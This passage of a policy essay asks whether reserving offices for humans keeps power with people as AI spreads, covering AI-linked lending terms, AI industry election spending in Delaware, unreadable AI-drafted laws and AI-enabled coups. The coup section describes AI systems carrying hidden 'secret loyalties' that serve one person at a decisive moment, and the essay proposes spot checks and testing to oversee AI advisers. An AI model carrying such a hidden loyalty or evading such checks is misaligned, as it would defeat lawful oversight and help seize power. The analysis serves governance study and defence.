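Contracts can also limit what people in human-only roles can do. A city might borrow $500 million from an AI-run lender and agree to repay it all at once if the council ever raises taxes on data centres. The councillors would all be human and could still vote for the tax, but the city could not afford the repayment. Cities make restrictive agreements with human lenders too, but in those cases the power stays with people instead of passing to an AI.

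A legislature could respond with planning rules, taxes or a ban on such loan conditions. Human-only rules therefore don't cover ownership and contract, but humans could still regulate both, provided that legislators act before the companies affected become too rich to oppose.

### Decisions that move to private firms

*s* can fall without anyone repealing a human-only rule. It falls whenever a company takes over a question that a public body used to settle, as when two businesses agree to use a machine arbitrator instead of a court. It also falls if new and important questions arise inside companies and never reach a public body. For example, developers mostly decide for themselves how an AI model should behave when a user asks for political or medical advice.

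Legislators now use software with limits that work similarly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the US House has bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, which refuses requests to criticise parties or politicians. That limit is sensible for an official tool, but a supplier could shape the tool's answers more subtly, for example by making it tend to describe some regulations as costly, and staff who relied on it might never notice.

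Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect a company that insists on close human oversight to lose business to one that lets AI choose suppliers and investments faster. They add that employing people involves payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while using AI involves few equivalent costs. So part of the pressure comes from laws that legislators could change.

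The change may be hard to see because AI will at first work alongside people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that humans will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business while producing things that match human values less well, those values lose influence even though people still do some of the work. Congressional offices already face a mild version of this competition. One Republican press secretary complained to reporters that offices with looser AI rules have an unfair advantage, because hers could "churn out so many op-eds" if it relaxed its own rules.

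Legislators can take back decisions that have been handed over, as Congress did when it let people who allege sexual harassment at work go to court even if they had signed an arbitration agreement. They are more likely to do so if the loss is sudden and has obvious victims. If a thousand firms each hand slightly more decisions to AI every year, there is no obvious point at which to propose a law.

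### Campaign money in Delaware

Companies cannot vote for Delaware's attorney general, but they can give money to groups that campaign in the election. The office matters to AI developers because it has some authority over the many companies incorporated in the state, including OpenAI.

In August 2026, a group called the Statehouse Fund launched a $500,000 advertising campaign for Delaware's incumbent attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who faced two opponents in the Democratic primary. *AI money floods into Delaware’s race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that the fund had received $525,000 from Public First Action, a national organisation that supports AI regulation, and that Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million since February. The advertising cost more than the roughly $475,000 that Jennings's own campaign had spent that year or still had in the bank, and four times the roughly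 $125,000 available to the challenger, Dwayne Bensing.

The advertisements praised Jennings's lawsuits against the Trump administration and did not appear to mention AI, so a voter who liked them would have had no reason to think about AI regulation. Bensing accused Jennings of "cozying up" to companies that an attorney general should regulate. Jennings's campaign manager called the fund a pro-regulation group, and Anthropic told Baker that its donations are for education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any candidate's election.

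Jennings won the primary easily (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*), and Democrats kept every statewide office in November (Byrne, 2026, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*). The money probably did not decide the race, since Jennings was an incumbent with the governor's support, and there is no evidence that Jennings promised anything in return. But the case shows that a company can help elect someone to an office it could never hold itself, and that voters may not learn its reasons. This kind of spending is growing. Carlin (2026), in *Delaware faces a future of outsized campaign spending*, puts outside spending in the state's lower-profile races at over $3 million, three times as much as in the last midterm elections.

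*Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that freed companies to spend on elections, makes this hard to limit. Jennings's own department, the Delaware Department of Justice, complained in June that the ruling protects outside groups from almost any limit on what they accept, spend or say (*AG Jennings defeats Koch billionaire-backed effort to upend Delaware’s election transparency laws*, 2026). An AI-run company would presumably claim the same freedom. But the justices in the majority defended that freedom partly by describing companies as associations of citizens, so a court might treat a company with no human members differently.

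For now, the AI industry's political spending partly cancels out because rival companies back opposing groups (WYSU, 2026). The super PAC Leading the Future gets most of its money from OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. It had $31 million ready for the midterms (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). Anthropic funds the other side. Candidates can therefore find a rich supporter whatever their view of AI regulation. Candidates who favored a policy that all the companies opposed, such as a heavy tax on AI profits, might not find one.

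### Governments that no longer need their citizens

A vote is worth more if the government has other reasons to care about the voter. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that governments' need for taxpayers, workers and soldiers helped produce schools and wider political rights. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971 partly because it was sending 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. If AI supplied the money, labor and military force, a government would have much less to lose by taking rights away.

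Kulveit and colleagues think the army and police restrain a government in two ways. A ruler who treats the population too badly also angers the soldiers who come from it, and they may overthrow the ruler or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. An AI force would have no relatives among the protesters, and rulers might prefer it for that reason. AI surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it started. People would then have no last resort if a government ignored an election result, and no rule about who can vote would restore it.

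Sharing AI's profits with everyone could make this problem worse, even if it replaced lost wages. Once most citizens live on government payments, they depend on the government more than it depends on them. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, the burden of keeping the economy working for humans has shifted to the state just as the state has less reason to carry it. Giving people shares in AI companies instead of monthly payments might help a little, since governments usually find it harder to confiscate property than to cut benefits.

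The argument may underrate votes. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state that gets rich from something other than its people's work does not have to turn against them. Established elections seem to give people some protection even when the state depends less on their work. But in both examples the state still needs people. Norway needs human police, and pensioners have working children who would object if somebody abolished elections. No country has yet tested whether voting rights would survive if the state did not need people at all.

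### Laws that people cannot follow

Reserved roles give humans less power if the people who hold them cannot understand the law. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could draft and interpret rules that suit machines and that no person can follow unaided. For example, an AI-run tax office might charge every business a different rate and change it every hour. Even if each rule were fair, a court could struggle to tell whether the office had broken any.

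Suppose AI drafts a 40,000-page bill. At two minutes a page, a legislator would need about 1,333 hours to read it, or 33 working weeks of 40 hours. Nearly every legislator would rely on a summary, probably one written by AI. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chance that the legislator is informed (E) has fallen close to zero, so the legislator has formal authority over the bill but hardly any real authority.

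Ordinary people have needed lawyers to deal with the law for centuries, and few legislators read long bills today. AI could help. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer might get a good explanation of a lease from a chatbot. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, uses AI to research policy and write legislation because lawmakers there have no full-time staff. Without it, such legislators might have to rely on lobbyists, whose interests they know differ from their own.

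AI may make law easier or harder to follow, depending on whether people can check one system against another. Legislators could ask models from different developers to explain the same bill, then look closely wherever the explanations differ. That would catch one developer's bias, but not a mistake that every model made. Simpler protections are to limit the length of bills or to let courts refuse to enforce a rule that a competent human lawyer cannot explain.

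### A few people with AI

The fourth premise fails most completely if a small group uses AI to seize power. Human-only rules offer little protection against this, because the group's members would be human and might already hold the offices that the rules reserve for humans.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that nobody has ever been able to take or hold a country alone. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building and the attempt collapsed within three days. Anyone planning a coup has had to worry about such refusals. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers could remove the worry, and Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which that might happen:

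1. A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that one person.
2. Someone involved in developing AI could build a *secret loyalty* into it, so that systems in the army or government appear to obey the law but serve that person at the decisive moment. If AI helps to build its successors, the loyalty could pass to them.
3. A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy.

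These dangers can arise even when AI does exactly what its controller wants. Making AI obedient addresses the fear that it will act against people, but an AI that obeys one person perfectly is ideally suited to helping that person stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to agree that AI systems must refuse to help with coups, to test systems for secret loyalties, and to share access to the most powerful systems among several bodies that can monitor one another.

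Their argument suggests that how many people share a power matters as well as whether they are human. A single minister, or the one human director whom Delaware requires on a board, is much easier to bribe or replace than an electorate of 20 million. Someone who also wanted human-only rules to guard against seizures of power by humans might extend them to jobs that the law has never had to reserve for humans. For example, a statute could require a substantial number of human officers to approve any use of armed force inside the country, and protect officers who refuse.

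Keeping so many people in jobs that machines could do better would be expensive, and foreign rivals might not do the same. A country might reasonably accept that cost for its army and courts but not for its tax office.

### What a reserved role still protects

The rules have some use despite these gaps, because the person with formal authority can still reject a proposal, and a subordinate who expects that will sometimes propose something better.

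Jennings used a power of this sort against OpenAI, which needed the approval of the attorneys general of Delaware and California to restructure around a for-profit company in 2025. Jennings agreed not to object in exchange for commitments that the non-profit's safety mission would come first, according to Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service. Bensing thinks the new structure is less safe than the old one, and ten former OpenAI employees had opposed the change, so Jennings may have settled for too little. Still, one of the world's richest AI companies had to bargain with a state official, and it could not have avoided this by offering someone else more money.

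A minister can use a veto over an AI adviser without reading all its recommendations. If the adviser slips in 20 bad ones and the minister thoroughly checks a random 5 percent of the total, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The American senator Elissa Slotkin has applied the same idea to people by introducing unannounced spot checks of how staff use AI. Checks only help if the minister can recognise a bad recommendation and manage without the adviser after finding one.

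Reserving these roles for humans also keeps a lawful way to reverse course. If human voters decide that AI has too much power in the courts or the economy, they can elect a parliament that takes it away. Formal authority can matter even after years of disuse. On 23 February 1981, armed men took Spain's parliament hostage in an attempted coup. King Juan Carlos had little say in daily government but was formally the head of the armed forces, and he ordered commanders to uphold the constitution. Most obeyed, and the coup failed by the next day. But they were human officers who accepted the king's right to command them. An AI force would have to recognise an elected parliament's authority in the same way. Whether it does depends on how developers build it, not on who may stand for election.

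The third benefit is that human-only rules draw a clear line. If an AI system takes a seat in parliament, everyone can see it and knows that everyone else can too, which makes opposition much easier to organise. By contrast, if AI drafts 60 percent of a country's laws one year and 70 percent the next, people will disagree about whether anything important has changed. In a small example from Albania, Prime Minister Edi Rama's decision to call the AI system Diella a minister ended up before the Constitutional Court, while governments elsewhere have brought AI into their offices with little fuss.

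Human-only rules can also reassure people too much, because they may see a human holding a post and assume that a human is making the decisions. Failures that the public doesn't notice might go uncorrected. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and more digital. Niu suspects that such governments absorb failures before the public hears of them, though they may have had fewer failures.

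Measurement could make it easier to see who holds real authority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. A parliament could likewise require courts and ministries to publish how often officials reject AI recommendations, and to test officials with a few deliberately faulty ones. The test matters because a falling rejection rate alone could mean either that officials have stopped thinking about the advice or that the advice has improved.
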